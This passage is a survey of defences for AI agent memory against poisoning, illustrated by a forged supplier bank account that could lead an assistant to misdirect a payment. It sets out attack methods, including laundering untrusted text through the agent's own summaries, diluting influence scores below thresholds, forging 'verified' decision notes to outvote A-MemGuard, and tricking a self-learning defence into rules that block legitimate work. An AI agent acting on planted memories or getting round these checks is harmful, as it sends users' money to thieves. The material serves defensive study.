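None of this shows that a search returned every record it should have. When the owner asks the assistant to pay Harlow, the store might return records 4, 5 and 6, each with a valid proof, and leave out record 2. Each proof shows only that its record belongs to the current store, so the checker finds nothing wrong and the assistant pays £3,100 without asking for approval.

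Saidi's MutMem protocols sign a receipt for each search. In the second version, a receipt for r results must come with exactly 13 + 5r pieces of evidence, in a fixed order. If the system signs a receipt for five results and an attacker then removes one before it reaches the checker, the checker receives 33 pieces instead of 38 and rejects them. But if the attacker removes a record before the system makes the receipt, the receipt covers only four results, so 33 pieces is the correct number.

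Evidence that the search ran correctly is still missing. For a search by meaning, the checker would have to compare the query with every record's vector, because any record might belong among the closest matches. This is easy with eight records, but with a million it largely defeats the purpose of a short proof. Large vector databases also often skip some comparisons to save time, so even a search that nobody has tampered with can miss a good match.

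A simpler defence for essential rules is to fetch them by record number instead of searching for them. If the payment software always requests record 2, a missing record or an invalid proof shows that something is wrong. Loading the entire memory into every session also works if the memory is small and the software checks all of it.

### Checking at every reading or auditing on a schedule

Researchers have studied the resources needed for such checks since 1991, when Manuel Blum and four colleagues introduced the *memory checker*. It sits between a user and a large store that may be faulty or controlled by an attacker, and it has a small amount of trusted storage. For every request, it must, with high probability, either return the correct value or raise an alarm. This guarantee covers requests for a particular record, such as "record 5", but not searches by meaning.

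Blum's group gave a construction whose trusted storage is about the size of a cryptographic key and which makes on the order of log n requests to the store for each read or write. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved that nobody can do much better. Any such checker must satisfy

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

where n is the size of the store, p is the amount of trusted storage, and q is the number of requests per operation. O(q) means "at most a constant multiple of q". Unless the trusted storage is nearly as large as the store, q has to grow at least as fast as log n / log log n, which is only a little slower than the height of a Merkle tree.

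A designer can make reads faster by making writes slower, or the reverse. In *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues gave constructions for a store of n records in which one kind of operation takes about log_d n storage accesses and the other about d × log_d n, for any chosen d. With a million records and d = 100, that is roughly 3 and 300 accesses, ignoring constant factors. Fast reads would suit an assistant that reads its memory far more often than it writes to it. But Boyle and colleagues show that if the number of accesses per read stays fixed as the store grows, the number per write must rise as a power of n.

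These limits apply to what Naor (2005) calls an online checker, which has to detect an error as soon as the store returns a wrong answer. An offline checker may wait until the end of a series of requests and then report whether all the answers were right. It can do this at a constant average cost per request. The usual method needs only two running totals in trusted storage:

1. Whenever the software writes a record, it attaches the time and adds a hash of the number, text and time to the "written" total.
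2. Whenever it reads a record, it adds what it read to the "read" total, then writes the record back with a new time.
3. At the end, it reads every record once more and compares the totals.

If the store returned the correct records, the software has read each item it wrote exactly once, and the totals match. If the attacker replayed the version of record 5 with 2093, that item enters the "read" total twice and the current version never enters it, so the totals differ. In *Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage*, Clarke, Gassend and colleagues extended the offline method to attackers who actively tamper with the store, and combined it with online checks.

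A nightly audit that recomputes the root from the store's current contents is weaker than checking the running totals. An attacker could change record 5 at ten in the morning, wait for the payment, and change it back by noon, and the audit would pass. The running totals would not match, because the software had read a false value during the day, but the firm would still find out only after the money had gone.

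Checking records only when the software reads them has the opposite weakness, because it misses changes to the rest of the store. If the attacker alters a rule that applies once a year, nobody will notice until the software next reads it. The firm should therefore check any record that can affect a payment when the software reads it, and also audit the whole store regularly. MutMem likewise separates verifying search results from verifying the whole store. Saidi says that audit reports should state when the audit ran and which copy it covered.

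### Tests on agent memory

Few researchers have tested these methods on agent memory. Chen and colleagues found that the work they reviewed was weak on persistent-memory integrity. *MutMem* (Saidi, August 2026) reports a fuller test on a memory engine called HOM-AIMOS.

The paper separates four properties. Retention means the engine still has the record and its history. Authorisation means a permitted party made the change. Integrity means an unauthorised change would be detectable. Truth means the record matches the world. Cryptography can support the first three but not truth. In one experiment, the engine correctly authenticated all 500 planted false passages, and a separate classifier kept them out of the search results.

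MutMem signs changes to a memory's weight, a number from 0.1 to 3.0 that affects how readily a search returns that memory. An attacker who lowered the weight of record 2 could make searches miss the approval rule without touching its text. Each signature covers the company, the memory, the old and new weights, and the hash of the related log entry. Another hash links each change to the one before it.

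Saidi tried seven kinds of forbidden change:

- editing the weight directly
- reusing a signature for a different memory
- reusing a signature for a different company
- "changing" a weight to the value it already had
- starting from an outdated weight
- going outside the permitted range
- creating a second branch of the history

The engine rejected all seven. In an isolated copy of the database, Saidi then tampered directly with a chain entry, a signature, the current weight, and the record of when each key was valid. The verifier detected all four changes. This confirms that the checks work as designed, but four tests are too few to give a detection rate against attackers who look for new methods.

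Across 20 signed changes, the median time per change was 4.865 milliseconds and the average storage was 966 bytes, excluding database indexes. Saidi timed the entire transaction on one machine, without an unsigned version for comparison, so the figures don't show how much the cryptography adds. They also apply only to weight changes, not to saving new text.

Saidi, an independent researcher, designed the system, the attacks and the tests alone, and no outside team has repeated the work. MutMem V2, from September, added verifiers written in two programming languages, which gave the same verdict and reason in all 72 test cases. This is good evidence that the protocol is precise enough for someone else to implement. Saidi did not rerun the August tests for V2 and labels their results "historical".

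*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the logs are gone and an investigator has only a copy of the store. When an AI system saves a memory, it often has several equally good options, such as which note to update or how to word a fact. *MEMMARK* uses a secret key to choose among them without changing how likely each option is overall. The system saves evidence of each choice beside the memory, adds that evidence to a Merkle tree for the session, and signs the root. The key's owner can later replay the choices and recover a hidden 40-bit identifier. In an untouched copy, the right key recovered all 40 bits and a wrong key recovered 15% of them.

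The researchers then tried nine attacks based on things that happen to memories during their lifetime. The table lists the alarm each one raised and the share of the identifier that survived the strongest version of the attack, averaged over three models on the memory system A-MEM.

| Attack | What it does to the saved evidence | Alarm | Identifier recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual edit | Alters the recorded probabilities | Failed commitment | 54% |
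| Paraphrase | Alters the context of a choice | Failed commitment | 45% |
| Supersession | Replaces the chosen option with another | Failed commitment | 53% |
| Relabelling | Alters the text of the chosen option | Failed commitment | 50% |
| Re-anchoring | Alters the context and reorders the options | Failed commitment | 35% |
| Pruning | Deletes entries at random | Missing leaves | 100% |
| Deduplication | Deletes repeated entries | Missing leaves | 100% |
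| Compaction | Removes one of the options | Failed commitment | 48% |
| Poisoning | Adds invented entries | Failed commitment | 72% |

A "failed commitment" means an entry no longer matches its hash, and "missing leaves" means entries have disappeared from the tree. The 100% figure for the two kinds of deletion covers only the entries that survived.

All nine attacks altered the saved evidence. None replaced only a remembered fact, such as an account number, and left the evidence stored with it unchanged, though a thief might try that first. Several of the attacks also resemble ordinary maintenance, so a product that merges or removes old memories every night could raise the same alarms. Zhang and colleagues leave telling routine changes from tampering to future work.

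### What Amazon tells developers to do

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes guidance for developers who run agents on its services. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* rates the risk of ignoring it as high. It asks developers to:

- divide memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, and share it only on purpose
- give each agent access only to the parts it needs
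- encrypt stored memories
- store an HMAC with each sensitive record and check it before the record influences a decision
- set alarms for attempts to read another partition and for bursts of writes from one agent
- stage practice poisoning attacks

AWS's memory service keeps a trail of changes and marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them. AWS acknowledges that this trail doesn't show whether someone altered a record outside the normal process. The HMACs are meant to detect those changes.

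The AWS guidance doesn't mention counters or a root hash for the whole store, and an HMAC on each record won't reveal that a record has been deleted or replaced with an old version. AWS says that integrity checks on reading catch "poisoning attempts", but they do so only if the attacker bypasses the normal way of writing. Dividing the memory limits how many people a false record can affect.

### Which check detects which kind of tampering

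The table assumes that the attacker can alter the store or the text on its way to the model but can't use the memory software to write records. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a signature shows who signed a record but not what the record was derived from. A falsehood that the assistant itself saved would therefore pass every check here.

| Kind of tampering | Hash beside each record | Signature on each record | Signed chain in the store | Current root held elsewhere, checked at reading | Current root held elsewhere, checked by nightly audit |
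|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the software reads the record | Yes, unless the attacker has removed it again |
| Changing | Only if the attacker leaves the old hash | Yes, except for a replayed old version | Yes, except by cutting off the end | Yes, when the software reads the record | Yes, unless the attacker has changed it back |
| Deleting | No | No | Yes, except by cutting off the end | Only if the software requests the record by number | Yes, unless the attacker has put it back |
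| Restoring an old state | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker has undone it |
| Faking at reading | No | Yes, except for a replayed old version | No | Yes | No |
| Withholding at reading | No | No | No | Only if the software requests the record by number | No |

An attacker can also fake a record while the software is reading its stored records, as with the invented checkpoint in the attack on LangGraph. To catch this, the check has to run after the attacker inserts the fake and before the software loads it.

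A signature check is reliable only if the signing key stays secret. Saidi notes that someone who steals an active key can authorise changes until the key is revoked. An attacker may not need to steal the key if the application gets its signatures from a separate key service, because anyone who takes over the application can have that service sign a false record.

The writer and the checker must also convert each record to exactly the same bytes, and different records must produce different bytes. If the software simply joins a record's number to its text before hashing, record 1 with the text "2 receipts were missing" and record 12 with the text " receipts were missing" both become "12 receipts were missing", so one signature fits both. Saidi prevents this by putting the length of each variable field in front of it. Programs can also write the same JSON data with its fields in a different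 order or its numbers in a different form, which would make an unchanged record fail the check, so Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict binary format. Vectors need similar care because a database that rounds or compresses them may not return the bytes that the software signed.

Finally, the check is only reliable if an attacker doesn't control the machine that runs it, since whoever controls the machine can also alter the check. Running the check in an enclave, as Opal does, protects it from the machine's operator, although researchers have found ways to extract information from enclaves. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that once an attacker controls the whole machine, nobody can trust new log entries. Earlier history remains reliable up to the last root saved outside that machine.

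## Tracing where each memory came from

A stranger emails the joinery firm an invoice that lists Harlow Timber's account as ending in 8802. The assistant reads it with the rest of the week's post and saves a summary that includes the line "Harlow Timber: pay account ending 8802". The memory software signs the summary as the assistant's own work, so it passes the hash, signature and log checks described earlier.

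Security researchers call this laundering. Untrusted content goes through a trusted step, here the assistant's own summary, and comes out looking trusted. To catch it, the system has to keep each record's provenance, which is where it came from and what earlier content went into it.

### How summaries lose their source

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had six small open models write memories from material that included hostile outside text. They counted a memory as laundered if it presented that text as the user's history, an established routine or something the user had confirmed. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, the models laundered 96–100% of the hostile text. With Qwen2.5 3B, 99% of the memories were laundered, even though only 8% of attacks immediately led to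 the harmful action. These models are old and had no instructions to track sources, so current assistants may do better.

Asking the model to mention the source in the memory's text didn't solve the problem. In tests on two of the models with invented scenarios, 97% and 100% of attacks still succeeded when the text contained these source cues but the system didn't enforce them. The system needs to store the source label separately, where the model can't rewrite it, and check it before acting.

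Summaries can also remove hedging. "An email says Harlow has changed banks" may become "Harlow has changed banks". *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents responded more to the missing hedging than to the missing attribution. Of five cases with GPT-4o mini, the stored memory lost its attribution in two and its hedging in four.

### How MemLineage labels a derived record

*MemLineage*, a design by Ouyang and Hou, adds a history of derivation to each signed record. It works as follows:

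1. When the software saves a record, it notes who wrote it and when, hashes of the original source and of the text the model had before it, and the record's "parents", which are the earlier records in that text.
2. It estimates each parent's influence on the new record, from 0 to 1.
3. It gives the new record a trust label based on its parents' labels, and signs everything together.
4. When the assistant later retrieves the record, the software checks the signature and shows the label with the text.
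5. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the labels of the records that support it.

There are four labels: trusted (0), derived from trusted content (1), derived from untrusted content (2) and external (3). Higher numbers mean more risk. The parents and their influences form a graph that runs from older records to newer ones. If w(p, c) is the influence of parent p on record c, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses, then

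trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ

The invoice has label 3. If it strongly influenced the summary, the summary gets label 3 too, even if the other 20 items in the week's post were harmless. The assistant's signature on the summary doesn't change its label.

Ouyang and Hou prove by induction on the number of steps that an untrusted label persists along any chain in which every influence is above τ. With no steps, the record is the untrusted source itself. Now suppose the label has reached one record in the chain. That record's influence on the next is above τ, so the rule includes it when selecting the riskiest parent, and the next record's label must be at least as risky. The label therefore reaches the end of the chain, however many sessions that takes.

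This follows almost directly from the rule. Meeting the theorem's condition is hard because the software has to measure influence well enough that no link in the chain falls to τ or below.

### When measured influence falls at each step

The simplest way to measure influence is to give every record in the model's context a score of 1. This never loses a link if the software has access to the whole context and τ is below 1, but it also spreads the untrusted label to records that the invoice barely affected. MemLineage can instead use a second language model to score each parent. A third method reads the model's internal attention values, but it requires open weights, and Ouyang and Hou left testing it to later work.

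A judge may become less confident as a chain gets longer. Ouyang and Hou model this by setting the influence at step K to 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1). The table applies their figures to an imagined chain that starts with the forged invoice, and shows the label each record gets at three thresholds.

| Step | Record containing 8802 | Influence of previous record | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
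| 1 | Summary of the week's post | 0.90 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 | Notes on suppliers | 0.63 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 3 | List of payments due | 0.44 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 4 | Month-end summary | 0.31 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 5 | Routine for paying suppliers | 0.22 | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted |

If the operator tested only one step, any threshold below 0.9 would look safe. But after five steps, a system with a threshold of 0.30 treats the false account number as trusted. Raising the threshold weakens protection because the system then ignores more parents.

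Ouyang and Hou say that a five-step chain needs a threshold of 0.10 or less, although the formula permits anything below about 0.216. The figures differ because they tested 0.10 and then 0.30, so 0.10 was the highest tested value that worked. A threshold of 0.20 would also work for this chain, but the influences come from a script rather than a real judge, so an operator would have good reason to leave a margin.

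### What the gate does, and how well it worked

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay Harlow's £3,100 invoice, and the assistant proposes to send the money to 8802. The gate looks up the records that contain this number and finds the untrusted label. It doesn't rely on the model to report which records it used. The operator can have the gate refuse the payment, ask the owner, or remove the untrusted text and let the model try again. If a trusted record gives another account number, the gate can also replace just the number, which here would restore 4417.

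Ouyang and Hou first ran three attacks on a scripted test bench with no language model. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an outsider's record had no recognised signature. They didn't stop a false record that arrived through a permitted route and got the agent's signature, or a false claim that the agent had summarised. The full system stopped all three. Each result is a single pass or fail, so the tests confirm that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would stop real attackers. The tests gave every parent an influence of 1, which avoids the fading problem.

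They then tested the gate with a live model on six banking tasks from AgentDojo, each paired with an attack. In the default set-up, only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence. In a second set-up, they told the agent to trust records returned by its tools, and all six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone. None succeeded with any version of MemLineage's gate. The agent completed two of the six user tasks when the gate only refused, the same as with no defence, and four when the gate replaced the attacker's values.

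The fall from six to zero is evidence that the gate works, but it doesn't test the tracing, because AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions and the researchers took the trusted values from the benchmark's correct answers. A more direct test had a model summarise an outside document in one session and use the summary in another. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With only 20 trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

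### Records with no strong parent

If no parent's influence is above τ, MemLineage labels the record as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this the conservative choice because a record shouldn't be treated as having an untrusted ancestor without evidence of one. They want the assistant to keep using ordinary memories, such as a reminder dictated by the owner, which has no parents.

But this default is the most permissive one available for a payment gate, as the paper acknowledges. An attacker could exploit it if the assistant saves a record without listing the invoice as a parent, if the attacker surrounds the false claim with harmless material so that the invoice's measured influence falls below τ, or if the claim passes through enough summaries for its influence to fade. Each of these methods worked in a scripted test. An invoice could also contain text instructing the judge to score it low.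 The designers guard against this by passing the invoice to the judge as quoted data, but they accept that some risk remains.

Stricter settings blocked all three, and only one of those settings caused a problem in the paper's four harmless test tasks. It made the gate refuse any sensitive action based on a record without parents, so the gate also refused to act on the user's own direct reminder. The firm could accept that for payments if the owner is willing to confirm them, but it would be more annoying for an assistant that sends routine emails.

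### Fixing authority by the channel of arrival

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that a defence shouldn't depend on a link that an attacker can weaken. Its system, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), sets a record's authority on arrival, based on the channel it came through. Content from the user or an approved tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an action but can't justify it, and outside content can't justify any action, however convincing it is.

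Louck identifies three ways to launder a record:

- **Summary.** The assistant rewrites the invoice in its own words.
- **Echo from a trusted tool.** The assistant passes the invoice to the firm's accounting program, which returns 8802 in a tidy supplier list.
- **False agreement.** The attacker sends several emails and puts up a web page, all giving the same account number.

Under TMA-NM, a summary keeps the lowest authority of anything that went into it. The same applies to a tool's output, so the tidy supplier list is untrusted if the program made it from an untrusted invoice, as it did here. Repeating a claim doesn't count as confirming it. The assistant can use an account number from outside only if two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the firm's supplier register and its bank, or if the owner approves. The owner's approval covers only one payment, of a specified amount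 to a specified account.

Louck wrote these rules as a formal model in the specification language TLA+ and had a program check every state the model could reach. In all 3,270 states, no untrusted record caused a sensitive action without the required confirmation or approval. When decisions in the model depended on a record's content or on links the attacker could break, the program found a successful attack.

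The model had only three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirmations. To extend the result, Louck used the program to confirm that no single step starting from a state that met a set of safety conditions could break the rule. He then argued by hand that this holds for any number of records and sessions. The proof covers only the rules, so a bug in the software that applies them could still let an attack through.

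Louck also tested TMA-NM and four alternatives on eight models from six companies. The table shows the share of trials in which the attack succeeded, and the share of legitimate actions based on unconfirmed outside information that went ahead without the user being asked.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Unconfirmed legitimate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% | 100% |
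| Tracing derivations | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Controlling data flow within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every defence in the table allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate test with Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 trials without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. The labels survived this rewriting because TMA-NM kept them in its own records, outside Mem0's text.

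The comparison counts less against the alternatives than it seems to. The 47% for tracing is based on the assumption that summarising removes the link to the source. MemLineage with every influence set to 1 would keep that link as long as it recorded the invoice as a parent. Louck also tried a version that refused to act whenever the history was unclear. This stopped attacks through summaries, but 74% of attacks through trusted tools still worked, and the defence blocked every legitimate action with an unclear history. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for protecting agent memory, makes a similar point about the single-session controls. Louck's version treated everything in memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show that every system of this kind would fail.

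TMA-NM doesn't fully solve the tracing problem either, because it depends on identifying which remembered value the agent used in an action. Louck supplied this information in his main tests. One supporting study relied on matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. Louck leaves a more reliable method for future work.

### When the label is wrong

All of TMA-NM's guarantees depend on the system identifying each channel correctly. Authentication helps, for example by requiring tools to sign their responses, but it proves only which tool replied. The firm's genuine email program can still deliver a stranger's invoice, so someone has to mark its output as untrusted and decide whether to trust the output of every other tool. A supplier portal is harder to classify because the firm might reasonably trust it, but a thief with Harlow's password could then change the account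 number there.

Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls sources that the system trusts. When the system required two confirmations, controlling one source wasn't enough, but 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero. When the two sources belonged to the same organisation, the system counted them as one and blocked the attack.

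However, the system requires these confirmations only if an *untrusted* record supports the action. If 8802 comes directly from the compromised portal, it is already labeled trusted, and under Louck's published procedure the payment goes ahead without a second source. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool could make a false value look trusted. Requiring two sources therefore protects against a false confirmation, but not against an original record wrongly labeled as trusted.

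Xu, Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels in their own system, a "memory firewall" that also gives each claim the authority of its least trusted source. They used 726 scenarios derived from real agent runs. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded. When they understated the risk of 10% of risky actions, about 11% succeeded. Missing labels were safer because the system treated an unknown source as untrusted. With 20% of the source labels missing, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate tasks.

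Two problems described earlier would produce the dangerous kind of false label. OpenMemory let any caller claim to be any user, so a stranger's record could have appeared to come from the owner. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put hidden instructions into the prompt as if the user had typed them. A system that trusts everything in the user's message would give those instructions its highest authority. PerMIT distinguishes text the user types from text the user pastes, and treats pasted text as untrusted. A developer could treat text that arrives through a link the same way.

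PerMIT also avoids the problem of choosing which tools to trust by treating all tool output as untrusted. At first, the main model can't read that output, but it gets a reference that it can pass to a tool. Before 8802 reached the payment program, PerMIT would show the exact number and its source to the owner, or to another model acting as a checker, and ask for approval. Jiang and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify the central guarantees for one user and runs of any length. By "trusted" they mean that someone has typed or approved a value, not that it is true, so the thief would still get paid if the owner approved 8802.

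### Useful memories that can't justify an action

When Harlow really did change banks in June, that news came from outside the firm too. If it came by email, 4417 and 8802 would have the same label, and the assistant couldn't use either number until the owner had checked it. *ClawMMU* (2026), another system for agent memory, applies this restriction most strictly. It gives tool output and web search results its lowest level of authority, so the model may read them but never act on them. Anything the model writes from them stays at that level until the owner raises it.

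When Louck removed TMA-NM's option to raise a record's authority, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. With the option, completion matched that of an undefended agent, but the agent had to ask the user about every action that relied on unconfirmed outside information. Louck has no data on how often real users would have two independent trusted sources for a routine action. A small joinery firm would rarely have them, so the owner would do most of the confirming.

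Frequent approval requests are a security problem because an owner who approves ten harmless payments a day may stop reading the details. PerMIT reduces the number of requests by letting the assistant reuse an approved value with the same tool. But the approval doesn't cover the payment's amount, purpose or other details, so it gives the owner less control than TMA-NM's single-use approval.

Letting another model do the checking saves the owner's time but loses some useful memories. Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on seven kinds of memory task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model, the average score was 97% when the checker always decided correctly and 83% when the small model Qwen 3.5 4B did the checking. With Kimi K2.5 as the main model, the scores were 91% and 71%. No attack succeeded in any of these four set-ups, so comparing attack success rates alone would have missed the difference.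 *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) criticizes the field for usually measuring whether attacks succeed and not whether the system is still useful.

How precisely the system applies its labels also matters a lot. Ouyang and Hou compared two gates on 13 legitimate actions in which the agent had both trusted and untrusted text in front of it. The first gate refused whenever any untrusted text was present, so it blocked all 13. The second checked each value separately, which kept out all the attacker's values and let the agent complete nine of the actions. The first kind of gate would stop the bookkeeping assistant from paying 4417 merely because a stranger's email was open.

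The amount of text in each summary also affects how far a deletion or an untrusted label spreads. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory, and erases the memory if any of those sources is deleted. Deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time. An untrusted label that followed the same links would spread just as far, so one forged invoice in a long session could stop the assistant from using most of that session's memories to justify a payment. The assistant could limit this by summarising each email separately.

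Most of these systems still let the model read untrusted memories so that it can use them to answer ordinary questions. Louck found that false memories still influenced answers under every defence he tested, including his own, which restricts only actions. If the owner asks which account Harlow uses, the assistant may answer 8802. TMA-NM is meant to show where the answer came from, but an owner in a hurry may not look. If she then types the number into a payment request, the system treats it as her own instruction, with full authority.

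## Screening what memories say and testing what they make the AI do

Labels based on origin don't help if a thief changes Harlow Timber's account in a supplier portal that the joinery firm trusts. The firm might still catch the false record by examining its content or by testing what the assistant does with it.

### Scoring a record's wording

A simple content check scores each new record for risk. It adds points for wording common in attacks, such as an order to ignore a rule, and holds back any record above a threshold. The security company Forcepoint has proposed such a score together with a check for contradictions, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The software could then reject, quarantine or flag a high-risk memory, or mark it as untrusted, ITPro reports.

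"Harlow Timber: pay account ending 8802" would score close to zero because it reads just like the true record. In tests in *SMSR* (2026), a filter based on wording reduced attack success rates only from 93–100% to 87–100%, and it stopped no attacks written fluently in the style of a company policy. Dash and colleagues tried four defences designed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. These gave incomplete protection against memory poisoning because they couldn't recognise hostile text that looked legitimate. Laundered records are even harder to detect because, as *MemLineage* points out, the assistant really did write the laundered summary, so its wording can't distinguish it from a harmless one.

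The software can also use a language model to judge each record. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tests a trust score from 0 to 1 for a hospital-records agent. The score combines a model's opinion of the agent's output with several other checks, including a search for phrases that redirect one patient's number to another. The score also falls as a record ages. The test used 101 hostile queries and two models.

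With GPT-4o mini, all 23 candidate records scored 0.4 or less, and the system rejected every one, including harmless records. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those were poisoned. The researchers conclude that developers need to calibrate the threshold carefully, but no threshold could have separated the poisoned records from the harmless ones among those 82, because they all had a perfect score of 1.0. The score also depended partly on the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital system wouldn't have.

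### Contradictions, combinations and triggers

A contradiction check compares a new record with related ones already in the store. The account ending in 8802 contradicts the one ending in 4417, so the software could hold the new record and ask the owner. This is probably the most useful content check for this fraud, but Harlow's genuine change of bank in June would have raised the same alarm. The check also misses a false account for a new supplier, because the store has no earlier account for it to contradict.

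Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, built a benchmark of 1,227 cases, which people checked by hand. It covers three kinds of attack:

- **Direct.** One record is openly false, such as a note that Harlow now uses 8802.
- **Combined.** Several plausible records do damage only together. One note might mention that Harlow has a second account, another that the second account is for oak, and a third that it ends in 8802.
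- **Triggered.** A record has no effect until a particular situation arises. For example, it might give a different account for payments in the last week of March.

The researchers tested ten models with three types of memory store. The table shows how often the agent later behaved as the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct | Combined | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
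| Language model judging each record before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Memory sanitisation from the hospital-records study | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check stopped about 90% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have worked, but only a little over half of the combined ones. Because it examines each record as it arrives, it can't detect a combination that doesn't exist yet. If the firm made the check strict enough to reject every plausible fragment, it would also reject ordinary notes about suppliers.

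The hospital-records defence did much better here than in its original test. No defence in the table reduced accuracy on clean tasks by more than 1.5 percentage points from the 94% achieved without a defence.

Combined attacks fail unless the agent retrieves all the pieces at once. With defences that act before a memory is saved, 39% of combined attacks got into memory but failed because the search didn't return the full set. When the search did return the full set, 84% succeeded. A defence that ranked search results by the reliability of their sources cut the success rate of combined attacks to 17%, but triggered attacks still succeeded 72% of the time.

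### Comparing the reasoning from several memories

A rule to deal with urgent-looking emails first seems sensible until a fraudulent email arrives that looks urgent. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, cite an earlier benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories, because they judged each one in isolation. A-MemGuard instead judges memories in the context of a particular request:

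1. It retrieves several memories related to the request. Most of the tests used four.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how that memory bears on the request. The system reduces the explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them.
3. It scores how far each chain departs from the others and discards any memory whose chain departs too far.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate memory. Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises the plan if it resembles one.

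If ρᵢ is the chain from memory mᵢ, S measures how far it departs from the K chains as a group, and τ is the threshold, the system keeps mᵢ when

S(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K}) ≤ τ

The paper's abstract reports a cut in attack success of over 95%, which matches the results at the retrieval stage in the hospital tests, where success fell from 100% to about 2%. Success for the whole attack fell less, from 100% to 6–36% in the hospital tests and from 28–54% to 18–43% in question answering. Against an attack that worked through ordinary queries, the defence cut success from about 67% to 23–26%.

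Retrieving more memories made the comparison more reliable. In one hospital set-up, attack success fell from 42% with two memories to 4% with eight. With the defence in place, the agent's accuracy on ordinary hospital tasks rose by about one percentage point or fell by up to 12, depending on the set-up.

The method assumes that most of the memories are sound. It also needs several memories relevant to the same question, but the joinery firm has only one record of Harlow's account. If a thief changes that record, there are no others to contradict it. If the thief instead adds a record of a second account, the two records conflict and neither has a majority. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the comparison when there is only one record, because one record can't form a consensus.

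An attacker might also exploit a defence that learns from past incidents. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a different defence, which writes itself new rules after seeing harmful behaviour. The attacker causes a real incident that leads the defence to write too broad a rule. The rule blocks the original attack, but it also keeps blocking legitimate work. A bookkeeping assistant might similarly respond to one fraud by refusing every supplier's request to change bank account details.

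### Forged reasoning

Agents also store records of their own past decisions, such as a note that they have already checked a supplier's details. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARMA, an attack that forges such notes. An attacker might give the bookkeeping assistant a forged note that someone had already verified Harlow's new account. The note contains no instruction to skip a check, so a filter for suspicious commands lets it through.

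The attacker needs a way to write to memory, such as a compromised plugin. They first plant three forged notes, then add ten more that cite the earlier ones as precedent and claim a growing number of successful runs. They mark the notes as the agent's own verified work. This makes the false history more likely to turn up in searches. It also defeats A-MemGuard, because the forged notes become the majority.

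With each of three models, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials against a hospital agent that had to decide whether to import patient data without checking it. Neither a keyword filter nor A-MemGuard reduced the rate. The attack was weaker when the agent had competing evidence. It succeeded in 52% of trials with a question-answering agent and 48% with a shopping agent, and A-MemGuard lowered these rates only to 46% and 38%. Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a payment, may be especially vulnerable.

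Their defence, SENTINEL, has five layers. The first looks for suspicious keywords, the next two label records by their declared source and reject those with a poor label, and the fourth searches for more suspicious patterns. The last layer, the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forgery:

- The record reads like the agent's own reasoning but comes from outside.
- It cites more past runs than the store contains.
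- It has an unusual number of stock phrases from decision logs.
- It claims a perfect record over many runs.
- Its opening follows a known template.

Each sign gets a score s from 0 to 1, and all five have equal weight:

F = 0.2 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

The Guard rejects a record if F is above 0.5. Two signs at full strength add up to only 0.4, so a forged record passes if the forger can suppress the other three.

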